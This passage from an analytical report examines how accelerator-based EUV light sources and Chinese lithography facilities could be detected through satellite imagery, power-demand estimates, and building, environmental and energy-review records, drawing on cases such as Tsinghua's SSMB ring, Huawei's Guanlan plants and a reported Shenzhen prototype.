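Deng and colleagues warn that a larger error would need more wiggler power. In their formula, the required power rises roughly with the square of the error, so doubling the error would raise the loss to nearly 400 kW. Estimates of the loss have already grown once, from the few kilowatts to 10 kW that Tang and Deng expected in 2022.

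The July paper does not give the ring's circumference. Tang and Deng's table for the earlier design lists 100 to 150 metres, and Deng's slides from the same year give about 150, with 100 possible after further work. Adding up the new ring's parts gives a rough estimate. The wigglers take 52 metres, and the bending sections might take another 60, which is what Tang and Deng allowed for 30 short cells. The lasers, undulator, injection point and radio-frequency cavity also need straight sections. The total is probably between 120 and 200 metres, so 150 remains a sensible working value. A circle with that circumference is 48 metres across.

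Zhangjiang Laboratory in Shanghai and its partners have an approach that does not depend on SSMB. In their design, described in *Lattice design of a storage-ring-based light source* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the electrons circulate in ordinary bunches. A fast magnet kicks a bunch out of the ring into a side line, where a laser and magnets microbunch it and it emits EUV. The side line then undoes most of the microbunching and returns the bunch to the ring, where it settles for 53 laps before the next kick. With 200 bunches used in turn, the side line delivers 6.55 million pulses a second.

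The abstract claims several hundred watts. The detailed calculation gives 227 watts from one undulator, or 201 when it accounts for electrons scattering off each other. The side line has room for two undulators, so 400 watts may be possible. Lu and colleagues have not yet worked out how the EUV emission disturbs the beam, and they call the kicker magnet a significant challenge.

### The power a ring would draw

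The Zhangjiang ring needs a lot of power to keep its beam steady. Each electron loses 1.1 MeV per lap, mostly in 12 superconducting wigglers. At a current of 1 ampere, one coulomb of electrons passes any point each second and loses 1.1 million joules per lap, so the radio-frequency system must supply the beam with 1.1 MW.

The total electricity demand is higher. If the amplifiers turn 55% of their electricity into radio waves, they need 2 MW for the beam alone. Cavity losses, magnets, refrigeration for the wigglers, the injector, pumps and chillers might add 1 to 3 MW. The last column of the table applies the same method to the other rings, with a smaller allowance for equipment in less demanding rings. These total power figures are estimates and could easily be wrong by half.

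| Design | Size | Beam energy | Current | EUV output | Power lost by the beam | Estimated wall power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tsinghua, 2022 | 100–150 m around | at least 400 MeV | at least 1 A | at least 1 kW | up to about 10 kW | 0.5–1.5 MW |
| Tsinghua, July 2026 | probably 120–200 m around | 600 MeV | 0.5 A | 1 kW | about 100 kW | 1–2 MW |
| Jiang and colleagues, 2021 | 158.4 m around | 1 GeV | 3 A | 2.5 kW | 2,100 kW | 5–7 MW |
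| Zhangjiang, November 2025 | 172.8 m around | 1.4 GeV | 1 A | 0.2 kW per undulator | 1,100 kW | 3–5 MW |
| KEK linac | hundreds of metres long | about 800 MeV | about 10 mA | about 10 kW | most of the beam's energy recovered | 5–10 MW |

The Zhangjiang ring would use as much electricity as two to four complete ASML scanners and produce enough EUV for one or two. Tsinghua's 2026 ring would use about as much as one scanner and could in principle supply four with 250 watts each, before losses in the beamlines. If both machines worked as designed, the Tsinghua ring would produce more EUV while using less electricity, which would make it harder to notice.

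Sharing a source would also make scanners harder to count. Tsinghua plans to put several lithography machines at each facility, with more than 1 kW for each machine, according to Deng's slides. An inspector who found one ring would know that EUV lithography was possible there, but would have to look inside to learn how many scanners it served.

### Linear accelerators

The other route is a free-electron laser, in which electrons pass once through a long undulator. The electrons interact with the light and form microbunches, which rapidly amplifies the light. Tang and Deng estimate that such a source could produce 1 to 10 kW of EUV light, would be hundreds of metres long and would cost several billion yuan. They estimate the cost of an SSMB ring at several hundred million to a billion yuan.

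KEK, the Japanese accelerator laboratory, has proposed a machine of this kind with a beam of roughly 800 MeV and 10 milliamperes. The beam carries about 8 MW of power, nearly all of which remains in the electrons after they emit EUV. To avoid wasting this power, KEK's design sends the used electrons back through the accelerator out of step with the radio waves, so that they return most of their energy to it. Tang and Deng consider this kind of energy recovery essential for any commercial free-electron laser source and list several parts of it as unsolved.

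The American effort is xLight, a start-up. NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces Finalization of CHIPS Incentives with xLight* (2026) announced a final award of $150 million on 2 June for a free-electron laser prototype at the Albany Nanotech Complex in New York State. The announcement does not include the machine's length or power demand.

A linac source would be the easiest accelerator to see. *New Projects in China* (Zhang 2025), a survey by a physicist at the Institute of High Energy Physics in Beijing, lists Shanghai's soft X-ray free-electron laser, which reaches 1.5 GeV, as 532 metres long. A lithography source needs less energy and could be shorter, and energy recovery lets a builder fold the machine into a narrow loop, but it would still need a very long shielded hall. The superconducting cavities also need a helium refrigeration plant, with compressors and gas tanks that usually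 stand outside.

An observer who spotted such an accelerator might not be able to tell what it was for. Zhang lists a proposed free-electron laser in Dalian with a superconducting 1 GeV linac and a wavelength range that includes EUV. It is a research project, but its hall would look much like that of a lithography source.

### A ring under a factory roof

A ring 172.8 metres around is about 55 metres across if it is circular. With room for shielding and access, the whole ring would fit under an ordinary rectangular roof in a hall 70 metres square (4,900 square metres). That is about one and a half times the floor area a newcomer would need to assemble five scanners a year, and smaller than many warehouses.

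The injector may be harder to house than the ring. Lu and colleagues top up their ring from a linac that brings electrons to the full 1.4 GeV. At a typical gain of 20 MeV per metre, the accelerating sections alone are 70 metres long, more than the width of the ring. A long, narrow wing attached to a squarish hall would be a useful sign. A 600 MeV injector for the Tsinghua ring needs only about 30 metres and could stay under the main roof. A builder could also avoid the long linac by adding a second ring that accelerates the electrons gradually. Zhang describes two planned Chinese light sources in which this booster shares a tunnel with the storage ring.

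Both ring designs need a thick concrete tunnel, because electrons that escape from the beam hit the walls and produce gamma rays and neutrons. The Zhangjiang beam would lose electrons quickly, with a lifetime of little more than an hour, but the escaping electrons would carry well under a watt in total. A tunnel 3 metres wide and 3 metres high inside, with walls and a roof a metre thick, would take about 1,900 cubic metres of concrete, or some 240 lorry loads. ASML's 2015 hall took nearly eight times as much concrete.

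Before the roof goes on, this tunnel would be visible from above as a closed loop of concrete about 50 metres across. Very few industrial buildings contain anything similar, although the round settling tanks at a sewage works can be nearly as large. An analyst would need an image from the few months when the loop is exposed. Afterwards the site would show an ordinary roof, a power connection and cooling equipment. For the Tsinghua design, the power connection and cooling equipment need not be larger than those of a medium-sized factory.

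Rings are hard to hide because so few exist. Tang and Deng count just over 50 synchrotron light sources worldwide, including those under construction. China has thousands of large cleanrooms, but an analyst could check all its known rings by name in a day or two. A ring that was on no list of research facilities would deserve immediate attention. A builder who cared most about secrecy would probably choose a plasma source, as the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex has done for commercial reasons.

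### Xiong'an and the wrong photograph

In September 2023 the *South China Morning Post* reported that the Tsinghua team was looking for a site. IO+'s *China’s new Great Leap Forward* reported talks with the authorities in Xiong'an, a new city south of Beijing, about where to build. Asia Business Daily's *Chinese Researchers Develop Semiconductor Lithography Equipment Technology... Promoting Localization Amid US Sanctions* said China was reportedly pushing to set up a large lithography factory there. Both articles trace back to the *South China Morning Post*, so they are not independent evidence, and they support only the claim that talks took place.

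An online rumour, accompanied by a picture of a huge construction site, claimed that Tsinghua had got around ASML by building a giant version of its machine in Xiong'an. Yicai Global's *China Electronics Engineering Design Institute Denies Country Is Building EUV Lithography Machine* reported that the picture actually showed the High Energy Photon Source (HEPS), a research ring in the Huairou district, on the opposite side of Beijing from Xiong'an.

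Anyone who knew the picture's scale could have seen that something was wrong, because HEPS is nine times as wide as the proposed Tsinghua ring. Zhang gives its circumference as 1,360.4 metres, which makes it about 433 metres across. The dates did not fit either, since Chinese planners approved HEPS in 2017 and construction began in June 2019, well before the Berlin team published its first result. IHEP's *Construction of China's High Energy Photon Source enters final stage* (2025) describes HEPS as a platform for materials science, chemical engineering and biomedicine.

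HEPS's stated photon energy range does not include the 13.5 nm light used in EUV lithography. Photons at that wavelength carry about 92 electronvolts, and Zhang gives the facility's range as 100 to 300,000 electronvolts. Its 6 GeV electrons suit it to X-rays.

This false alarm was easy to clear up because HEPS is a public project with published dimensions and its designers were willing to comment. The people who made the error already believed that an accelerator for lithography was being built, and then found a picture of an accelerator. A professional analyst who started from the newspaper report could make the same mistake less obviously with a smaller ring.

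The public record on the real SSMB project contains much better evidence of a research programme than of a building site. Deng's slides from October 2022 described the EUV ring as "under in-depth study and trying to get fund". In September 2025, Pan, Chao and colleagues (2025) said in *Steady state microbunching high power light source* that they had proposed a complete kilowatt design and were still researching the key technologies. Zhang's survey the following month included no SSMB ring, but it covered only research facilities, and Zhang did not claim it was complete.

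*The lattice design for very high average power steady-state microbunching* (Zhao, Pan and colleagues, 2026), an abstract for a May 2026 conference, describes a 350-watt ring with all parameters "self-consistent for the first time", which suggests that the earlier designs were not fully self-consistent. The July 2026 paper lists ordinary research grants as its funding and leaves several problems for later work, including how to keep the lasers synchronized with the electrons.

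However, a post in *Chinese semiconductor thread II*, on a military discussion forum, says that Tsinghua is leading the construction of SSMB-EUV as a major national science facility. The post gives no address or date, and "construction" may refer to the programme as a whole. A finished EUV ring is very unlikely to exist, because the team was still changing the basic scheme this summer, but a smaller ring for testing components is quite possible. The newspaper report placed the talks in Xiong'an, but none of these sources shows that construction has started there.

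### Telling a lithography source from a research ring

The research facility that most resembles a lithography ring is the Ultrafast Transient Experimental Facility in Chongqing. Zhang describes a 500 MeV linac and a 500 MeV storage ring with a current of 0.5 amperes. Tsinghua's 2026 design has the same current and an energy of 600 MeV. The Chongqing ring is 76.78 metres around and covers photon energies from 7 to 100 electronvolts, including the 92 that EUV lithography needs. Construction was due to run from 2022 to 2026. Nothing suggests that it is anything other than a research facility, and an ordinary ring of this kind would produce only watts of EUV. But a lithography ring of similar energy could look much the same from above.

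Shielding does not distinguish a lithography ring from a research ring, because both need it. The injector is only slightly more useful, since the Chongqing ring and a new research ring in Hefei both have linacs that bring electrons to full energy, as a lithography ring might. Tsinghua's 2022 plan added an unusual small extra ring to smooth out the stream of electrons before injection, but from outside it would look like a booster. Radiation-safety filings, where the authorities publish them, may contain more information about the beam than any picture.

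The beamlines are more informative. A research ring sends light in many directions to serve as many users as possible. Zhang counts 10 beamlines at the older Hefei ring, 34 at the Shanghai Synchrotron Radiation Facility and 14 in the first phase of HEPS, which has space for up to 90. A wide experimental floor therefore surrounds each ring. A lithography source needs only a few beamlines, and they would all lead to cleanrooms with stable floors and enough height for scanners. A ring with a large cleanroom on one side and no experimental floor on the others would be hard to explain as a user facility. Counting beamlines alone could mislead, since the Chongqing ring starts with one.

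Power demand would expose some designs. The new Hefei ring is about 480 metres around, and its beam will lose between 140 and 210 kW. The Zhangjiang ring would lose 1,100 kW in little more than a third of the length, or 15 to 20 times as much per metre. A small ring with a multi-megawatt supply and matching cooling plant would therefore be suspicious. This test would not identify Tsinghua's 2026 design, which is 150 metres around and would lose only about twice as much per metre as the Hefei ring. That difference is smaller than the uncertainty about the rest of the site's power use.

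Hydrogen use is a poor indicator of accelerator-based EUV lithography. Undulators produce light without debris, so a scanner attached to a storage ring would need far less hydrogen than an ASML machine, and a site with no outdoor hydrogen tank could still be printing chips.

Who uses a ring may reveal its purpose sooner than its equipment does. Research rings serve outside scientists, so their operators announce beamlines and invite applications for time on them, and the rings appear in the resulting papers. A working ring that had drawn power for a year without producing users or papers would stand out among the few dozen in the world, even if its roof looked like the others.

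## What satellite images have shown and missed

Anyone looking for piles, tall roofs or new cooling plant at a distant site would normally start with satellite images. Companies sell images of almost any place on Earth, and journalists and researchers have used them to study several sites in China's chip effort. They could see large buildings going up, but they learned from people and documents what the buildings were for and which firms were inside.

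### How analysts read a site from orbit

Ground resolution is the width of ground that one pixel covers. Planet Labs, an American company, photographs most of the world's land nearly every day at about 3 metres per pixel. The sharpest commercial satellites reach about 30 centimetres, but mostly photograph places customers request. A hall of 3,100 square metres, enough for a newcomer to assemble five EUV scanners a year, is about 19 pixels across in the coarser images and 186 in the sharper ones. In the coarser images, a cooling fan 4 metres wide is only a pixel or two across, and the head of a half-metre pile is too small to see.

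Shadows give the height of a building:

height = shadow length × tan(angle of the sun above the horizon)

With the sun at 45 degrees, a 14-metre hall casts a 14-metre shadow. Misjudging the end of the shadow by one pixel changes the estimated height by 30 centimetres in a sharp image and by 3 metres, nearly a full storey, in a coarse one.

Revisit time is the interval before a satellite can photograph the same spot again, and cloud often lengthens the gap between usable pictures. Suppose an analyst orders one sharp picture a month and cloud spoils 60% of them. If the concrete tunnel of a storage ring is open to the sky for three months, cloud would spoil all three pictures about one time in five (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.22). Daily coarse images would almost certainly include some clear days, and a loop 50 metres across would still be about 17 pixels wide, so frequent pictures are more useful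 than sharp ones for finding a shape like that.

Analysts mostly compare two images of the same place from different dates and mark what has changed, which picks out one new roof in a district of old ones. A longer series shows roughly when each stage of construction began. Because satellite companies keep old images, someone who learns an address years later can still see how the building went up. These methods depend on changes outdoors, and a prototype installed in an old factory might cause hardly any.

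Radar satellites send out their own microwaves, so they work at night and through cloud. Steel reflects microwaves strongly, so radar images can show how far a steel frame has risen during a rainy month when cloud blocks every optical image, but radar cannot penetrate a metal roof.

Radar satellites can also measure very small movements of the ground. Analysts compare the phase of the returning waves, meaning their position in the wave cycle, on two passes. At a wavelength of 3 centimetres, ground that sinks by 1 millimetre lengthens the round trip by 2 millimetres, which shifts the phase by a fifteenth of a cycle. Engineers at a satellite factory in Wuxi, in eastern China, claimed in Xinhua's *Across China* (2026) that their radar satellites detect millimetre movements around the clock, though objects a millimetre wide remain far too small to see. At a scanner site, the method might reveal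 a floor that stays put while the car park around it sinks, which would hint at deep piles, but many ordinary buildings stand on deep piles too.

Satellite images sometimes show whether a building is in use. In August 2026 the research group Epoch AI judged one building at Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, to be operational because it was complete and coloured traces appeared on some of its cooling-tower fans. Many satellites record each colour at a slightly different moment, so a turning blade leaves a coloured smear. Thermal images can give a similar hint. A moving fan suggests that something inside is giving off heat, but almost anything could be the source. Satellite images showed that the data centres had replaced villages, but *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) relied on Huawei documentation about the servers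 to argue that much of the campus was for AI.

### What the roof hides

A building reveals most about its inside before it is finished.

| Phase | What a good image can show | What it says about the use |
|---|---|---|
| Clearing and excavation | Demolished houses, the outline and depth of the pit | The size of the plot and any basement, but hardly the purpose |
| Piling | Rigs and a grid of pile heads | How heavy or how still the floor has to be |
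| Slab and steel frame | Column spacing, room heights, separate foundation blocks | The best view of the layout, including any block set apart to protect a machine from vibration |
| Roof and roof plant | Fresh-air units, ducts, chillers | Whether the building needs clean air, and roughly how much cooling |
| Fitting out and operation | Lorries, crates, turning fans | Whether the building is in use, but little about what it makes |

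Analysts need the higher-resolution type of image to see the middle phases. An analyst who starts after those phases have ended and has no archived images can use only the last two rows of the table.

A finished cleanroom building is usually a wide box with few windows, tall for its number of floors, with air units and cooling plant on or near the roof. Chip fabs, display factories and scanner assembly halls can all look like this because they need clean air and stable floors. But fabs and display plants handle chemicals on a large scale, so they have gas tanks or a nitrogen plant in the yard, exhaust scrubbers and a wastewater works. Display plants process sheets of glass up to about three metres across, and their buildings can be several hundred metres long. A scanner assembly hall is smaller and uses much smaller quantities of chemicals.

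That suggests analysts should look for a tall cleanroom with plenty of cooling and no chemical yard. But they could miss a scanner hall that shares the yard of a fab next door, and the Wuxi satellite factory would probably be a false positive. Xinhua describes a dust-free workshop with huge vacuum chambers and vibration tables beside the assembly area, where the company can build more than 150 satellites a year.

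### Three factories in Guanlan

In May 2025 the Financial Times reported that Huawei was the key player behind three new semiconductor plants in Guanlan, a district of Shenzhen. The case matters for lithography because one plant reportedly belongs to SiCarrier, a maker of chipmaking tools. According to *FT*, Asia Business Daily's summary of the article, SiCarrier came out of a Huawei-affiliated laboratory in 2021 and is developing advanced DUV equipment through a subsidiary. Another plant reportedly belongs to the memory-chip maker SwaySure. The Financial Times's sources said Huawei itself ran the third and would make 7-nanometre processors there for phones and AI.

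The images came from Planet Labs. heise online's *Huawei is now apparently also a chip manufacturer* shows one from 2022 and one from April 2025, and the three large complexes appear in the later one. OODA Loop's *Satellite images reveal Huawei’s advanced chip production line in China*, which reproduces the opening of the Financial Times article, describes factories that share a distinctive style and rose rapidly after construction began in 2022. The SiCarrier and SwaySure plants were finished in 2024, according to TecnoAndroid's *Huawei costruisce fabbriche segrete di chip per combattere le sanzioni statunitensi*.

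The images are good evidence of the buildings' location, size and speed of construction. The shared style may point to a common client, although a shared architect or developer could also explain it. The similarity also means that a building's appearance may not distinguish a toolmaker from a chipmaker. A chipmaking equipment firm and a memory chip firm put up buildings so alike that the newspaper described them together.

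For the names, the newspaper cited several people familiar with the matter and its own reporters' visits "near the locations", not the satellite images. The reporters may never have gone inside. Some retellings make stronger claims, such as heise online's, which described on-site inspections and said Huawei had reportedly put its plant into operation. But TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Builds 7nm AI Chip Line* (2025) and Asia Business Daily both cite the Financial Times as saying that full operation was at least a year away. According to TrendForce, this was because Huawei planned to rely heavily on Chinese equipment that was still unproven in production. The April image could not have shown whether the plant was operating, since a fab can look complete from above for many months while engineers install and adjust the machines.

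Control of the plants is also disputed. Huawei has denied any connection with SiCarrier and SwaySure, but the Financial Times reported that Huawei attracts investment for them and shares staff and technology with them. Stokols (2026) points out in *China's Chip cities* that China's company register names a Shenzhen city investment firm as SiCarrier's sole owner, while the US Commerce Department lists "Huawei Starlight Engineering Department" among SiCarrier's aliases. Both records could be accurate, since the city could own SiCarrier while Huawei directs it.

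Sources also disagree about which firm runs which building. Tsai and Li, in *Huawei's quiet IDM ambition*, cite sources who say that the fab attributed to Huawei was probably SwaySure's. They add that the South Korean outlet The Elec used satellite images to conclude that SwaySure runs three fabs, one of them reportedly equipped only with SiCarrier's tools. It is unclear whether these are the same three buildings. If they are, two newsrooms have looked at the same buildings and listed different occupants. The difference matters for counting scanners, because a lithography developer has its own plant in Guanlan on one list but only supplies machines to a chipmaker on the other.

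Later coverage has sometimes overstated what the images revealed. TechRadar's *Leaving Apple, Intel, and Nvidia in the dust?* dates the first link between Huawei and SwaySure to the images of 2025. But Nikkei Asia's *Inside Huawei's mission to boost China's tech prowess* had already reported in December 2024, from people it interviewed, that Huawei's support was instrumental in SwaySure's progress. Even earlier, an American industry association had named SwaySure as part of a secret Huawei network, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Builds Secret Fab Network to Avoid U.S. Sanctions*. The images added an address and a construction date to these existing suspicions.

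People can wrongly suspect a facility even when the satellite image is clear. A post quoted by Hutcheson (2025) in *The Chip Insider®*, for example, still described the High Energy Photon Source near Beijing as an EUV source.

### Neighbours and bridges

Images are more useful for showing which facilities are next to each other. *Fab Whack-A-Mole* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024) uses them to argue that Chinese chipmakers get round American sanctions by building in pairs, with one company on the Entity List (the American trade blacklist) and an unlisted company next door. Its examples include Pengjin High-Tech, then unlisted, which was building a cleanroom across the street from PXW, a listed maker of advanced chips. It also describes two fabs of SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, joined by a wafer bridge, an enclosed passage with an automated overhead track that can carry wafers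 between the buildings.

The satellite images show that the buildings are close together and show the bridge from outside, but what crosses the bridge has to be inferred. Patel and colleagues ask whether readers believe the two SMIC fabs share nothing. That is a fair question, but it is not evidence that any particular wafer crossed.

Bridges between buildings would also matter to a cap on scanners, because an undeclared scanner would not have to be inside the fab that used it. Wafers could cross to the building next door for exposure and return for the remaining steps. An inspector who checked only the declared fab would miss the scanner, so inspections should cover all buildings that satellite images show are connected by bridges, even if the buildings operate under different names.

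### The EUV prototype that nobody spotted

The known case closest to this subject, by contrast, became public mainly through two people with knowledge of the project. Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025) revealed on 18 December that a team in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen had completed a prototype EUV machine early that year. The machine produced EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. Reuters gave no address and cited no satellite images.

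Nobody appears to have published an image analysis identifying the site before that report, or to have publicly located it since. Intelligence agencies have better satellites and other sources, so they may have known about the machine much earlier, but outsiders cannot judge what is in classified files. The case is therefore a miss for public image analysis but weak evidence of what governments can see.

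ASML's most advanced EUV systems are about the size of a school bus and weigh 180 tons, Reuters noted. After failing to match that size, the Shenzhen team made its machine many times larger to get more power, and it filled nearly an entire factory floor. If a bus covers 30 square metres and "many times" means ten to thirty, the machine covers 300 to 900 square metres. Even the upper figure is less than a third of the hall that a newcomer would need to build five scanners a year, and a machine that size would fit inside many ordinary buildings in Shenzhen.

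Reuters did not say whether the building was new. If the team moved into an existing factory, satellite images from different dates would have shown little change. According to Reuters, the project salvaged components from older ASML machines and bought others second-hand, sometimes through chains of intermediary companies that hid the final buyer. Deliveries may also have been inconspicuous, because such parts could have arrived in ordinary lorries over many months.

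Secrecy measures inside the compound focused on people. Recruits from ASML received identity cards in false names and had to use those names at work. Huawei kept its chip teams isolated from each other, and staff often slept on site during the week. Worker housing would not distinguish the compound in satellite images, because many Chinese factories have dormitories. People who knew of the project still told journalists about it.

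In March 2025, before Reuters reported on the Shenzhen machine, some Chinese media said Huawei was testing a customised EUV machine at a factory in neighbouring Dongguan, according to Asia Times. They credited the Changchun Institute of Optics with the optical systems, and Reuters' sources later said the same institute had a central part in the Shenzhen machine. The two reports may describe two machines, or one machine with one of the cities wrong. The first report may also have been a rumour that happened to be partly right. An analyst who relied on it could have spent the spring studying factories in the wrong city.

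The Reuters account is probably right in outline, but no picture confirms it, and its details, including the size of the machine, rest on the word of a handful of people. heise online's *China is said to have a functioning EUV lithography system* warns that reports of Chinese chip breakthroughs are often false, through mistranslation or propaganda, but treats this one as a realistic view of the industry. The Global Times, a newspaper aligned with the Communist Party, attacked the reliance on unnamed sources. However, Asia Times pointed out that the newspaper did not deny that a high-security EUV laboratory exists in Guangdong, the province that includes both cities.

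An analyst searching for the building from orbit would have enough pictures but would not know what to look for. The obvious signs would be a cleanroom's air units and some extra cooling, and many electronics companies in Shenzhen have both. Looking at every candidate would take little time by comparison. If 5,000 factory buildings in Shenzhen are large enough, one analyst spending two minutes on each could look at all of them in about 170 hours, or roughly a month of work.

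The builders may keep their advantage for some time. An analyst cited in Tom's Hardware's *China's EUV technology 'at a similar stage to ASML in 2004'* puts Chinese EUV at about the point ASML had reached two years before it shipped its first pre-commercial tools. If that is right, the programme still consists of a few machines and does not yet need a special assembly hall.

### A visible campus with an unseen laboratory

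Huawei spent three years and about 10 billion yuan on its largest research centre, at Lianqiu Lake on the western edge of Shanghai. The campus has 104 buildings in eight blocks, more than 40,000 offices and its own railway, according to The Next Web's *Beijing put Huawei’s secret chip lab on national TV* (2026). The buildings were too large a project to hide, and anyone with a series of satellite images could have followed all of it.

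The campus's general purpose was public too. In December 2024 Nikkei Asia described the unfinished site as a centre for chip design and for developing semiconductor equipment, beside a picture that the local district government had posted on social media. But the public first saw the chip laboratory on the campus in May 2026, when the main state television news showed Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, guiding Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang through the Chip Fundamental Technology Research Laboratory. The Next Web says that intelligence analysts and people in the industry already knew it existed. The broadcast did not disclose what the laboratory is developing, which may or may not include lithography.

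Satellite images of this campus can check claims about its size better than claims about its use. The Next Web gives the area as 2,600 acres, or about 10.5 square kilometres. The figure may be in mu, a Chinese unit equal to a fifteenth of a hectare, which would make the campus only 1.7 square kilometres. Measuring the campus on a satellite image would quickly settle the question. Working out which of the 104 roofs covers the chip laboratory is much harder. Rooftop air units might shorten the list, but a laboratory that designs circuits or tests small components may not need many. Television footage can help when a window shows a recognisable view outside, although the cleanest rooms rarely have windows.

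## Building, environmental and radiation-safety records

Analysts can sometimes use paperwork to identify what is inside a building when satellite images cannot show it, because the records also cover work done entirely indoors. Anyone who builds or refits a large technical building has to deal with land offices, planners, environmental officials, contractors and a grid company, and several of them publish part of what they receive. But the builder supplies most of the information, and the public copy often leaves out the most useful part.

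### Which papers a building produces

An ordinary company project in China produces roughly these records, though some of the steps overlap.

| Record | Usual timing | Main contents | Public in China? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project registration | At the start | Owner, project name, location, planned investment | Usually a short entry |
| Land sale | Before the planning permits | Plot, area, permitted use, price, buyer | Yes |
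| Planning permit | Before construction | Floor area, height, site layout | Usually |
| Environmental impact filing | Before construction | Location, cost, materials, equipment, process, emissions | Yes, often with deletions |
| Energy-use review | Before construction | Expected annual energy use | Sometimes the decision, rarely the full report |
| Construction tender | Before each package of work | Scope, floor area, budget, deadline | Mostly when public money pays |
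| Grid application | Before or during construction | Requested capacity and voltage | No |
| Completion notice | After trial operation | Dates, contractors, measured emissions | Yes, often with deletions |

Registration gives the project a code that later documents repeat, so someone who finds one record can use the code to search for the others. A tenant leaves fewer records, because the land sale and planning permit are in the landlord's name and may be years old.

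The Netherlands is more open. Dutch municipalities publish permit applications and decisions, and neighbours can inspect the drawings and object. ASML also has reasons to publicise its second campus near Eindhoven.

The electricity a project of that size needs makes it even harder to hide. In June 2022 TenneT, the Dutch national grid operator, announced that the grid in ASML's province, North Brabant, had no room for new large users. A request for capacity like ASML's therefore depends on new lines and substations, which need their own public permits. In March 2024 the Dutch government promised €2.5 billion for the Eindhoven region, partly for the power grid, to keep ASML from expanding elsewhere. However, Dutch grid companies keep each customer's contracted capacity confidential.

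A secret programme would need far less power than Veldhoven. A newcomer's hall running two EUV scanners might draw 2.5 MW, plus the cleanroom's load. In China, an ordinary 10-kilovolt cable can carry that, and lines below 100 kilovolts need no environmental filing. Grid planners expected Shenzhen's peak load to reach about 26,700 MW in 2026, so the hall would add roughly one ten-thousandth to it.

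### An optics plant and two equipment makers

Beijing Guowang Optics is widely reported to develop optics for Chinese lithography scanners. In a November 2024 tender notice, the company invited builders to apply for work on its "No. 1 production building" at 15 Jingsheng South Street in Beijing's Tongzhou district. The notice lists an area of 58,311.7 square metres, an estimated contract value of 330 million yuan and a deadline of 181 days. According to the notice, a local state-owned enterprise is paying the full cost from its own funds.

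The scope of work shows more about the building's purpose than its roof would. It covers cleanroom fittings, two grades of chilled water, process cooling water, pure water, wastewater treatment, vacuum, bulk and special gases, and separate exhausts for acids, heat and organic vapours. It also includes explosion-proof fans, which suggest flammable gases or solvents. An analyst could conclude that the building will house precision manufacturing with wet chemistry, which fits the cleaning and coating of optics.

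The floor area is more than twice what Zeiss is adding at Oberkochen and almost nineteen times the area of the hall a newcomer would need to assemble five EUV scanners a year. But the figure probably covers the whole building, since the average cost is only about 5,700 yuan per square metre. The notice does not specify the cleanroom's size, the products, the production machines or the electricity demand. It does not contain the word "lithography", and the project's title refers only to "high-precision environmental control". Builders could download the detailed documents only with a digital identity key.

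Most of this work took place inside an existing building, so satellite images might have shown little more than new equipment on the roof. The notice gave the address and the type of work before the work began. However, an analyst would have needed the company's name to find it, because a search for cleanroom tenders would also return those from drug makers, battery plants and hospitals.

Environmental filings cover more companies, including private ones. China requires a full report for projects with the largest expected environmental effects, a shorter form for those with moderate effects, and a brief online registration or nothing for the rest. The shorter form starts with a page of basic facts. In a 2025 filing for a Wuxi plant that will make machines for coating wafers with thin films, that page gives the plot's coordinates, its area of 33,888 square metres, an investment of 1.016 billion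 yuan and a construction time of 14 months.

The same page quotes a rule that makers of specialised electronic machinery must file the form unless they only cut, weld or assemble, and use less than 10 tonnes of low-solvent paint a year. A laboratory must file only if it produces waste gas, wastewater or hazardous waste. A hall where technicians assemble finished scanner modules could therefore be exempt. The rule is more likely to require a form for optics work, or for an EUV test stand that produces tin waste and hydrogen exhaust.

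Shanghai, where the reported manufacturer of China's immersion scanners is based, may require even less environmental review. In March 2024 the Shanghai Municipal Bureau of Ecology and Environment announced measures to support the chip industry, including equipment makers. The first was to "optimise" the rules on which projects need which kind of environmental review.

Even a small project can appear in these records. Beijing's Yitang Semiconductor filed a 20-million-yuan equipment-development project as a laboratory. The form lists the street address and coordinates, a construction time of two months, and a land area of zero because the work is inside an existing site. It also lists chlorine in the exhaust. Chlorine is common in chip etching but has no obvious role in a tin-based EUV source, so chemicals like this can help rule a site out.

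### Who has to report electricity use

Energy-use reviews come closest to providing the figure an analyst most wants. The 2023 rules from the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, set two thresholds in tonnes of coal equivalent, a unit that converts every form of energy into the amount of coal with the same heat content.

- A project needs no separate energy report if it uses less than 1,000 tonnes of coal equivalent a year in total, and less than 5 GWh of electricity.
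- The provincial authority must review any project that uses 10,000 tonnes or more. For those in between, each province decides who does the review.

Ten thousand tonnes of coal is equivalent to about 81 GWh of electricity at the standard conversion of 0.1229 kilograms per kilowatt-hour. The lower threshold of 5 GWh equals an average load of 570 kilowatts over a year. The table applies these thresholds to machines from earlier sections, excluding their cleanrooms and offices, and assumes that every machine except the first stand runs all year.

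| Site | Average load | Electricity per year | Review under the 2023 rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 MW source test stand, two hours a day | 0.08 MW | 0.7 GWh | None |
| Two immersion scanners under test | 0.3 MW | 3 GWh | None |
| 1 MW source test stand, all day | 1 MW | 9 GWh | Yes |
| Hall with two EUV scanners running | 2.5 MW | 22 GWh | Yes |
| Tsinghua's 2026 storage ring | 1–2 MW | 9–18 GWh | Yes |
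| Zhangjiang storage ring | 3–5 MW | 26–44 GWh | Yes |
| KEK-type linear accelerator | 5–10 MW | 44–88 GWh | Yes, perhaps provincial |

A 1 MW test stand could run for more than 13 hours a day without having to be reported, if nothing else on the site used much energy. A development team would rarely run an early light source that long. The reporting threshold would therefore catch series production of EUV scanners and most accelerators, but probably not the early work that would give the longest warning.

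A project that moves into an old factory still needs an energy review. In October 2025 Shaanxi province's Development and Reform Commission published rules under a new national order that bar projects from starting construction before the review. A project that only buys equipment counts as started once the machines have arrived and installation begins. A draft from Beijing's Development and Reform Commission under the same order adds a carbon emissions assessment to the energy review. The new national order may also have changed the 2023 thresholds.

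A published decision often gives expected annual electricity use, which an analyst can convert into an average load, but the published figure is a forecast made before construction. Metered data would be better evidence, but China does not publish it for individual customers.

### Accelerators need a filing of their own

Radiation law applies to accelerators regardless of how much electricity they use. China puts any non-medical accelerator with a particle energy of 100 MeV or more in Class I, its strictest category for radiation-producing machines, which requires a full environmental report.

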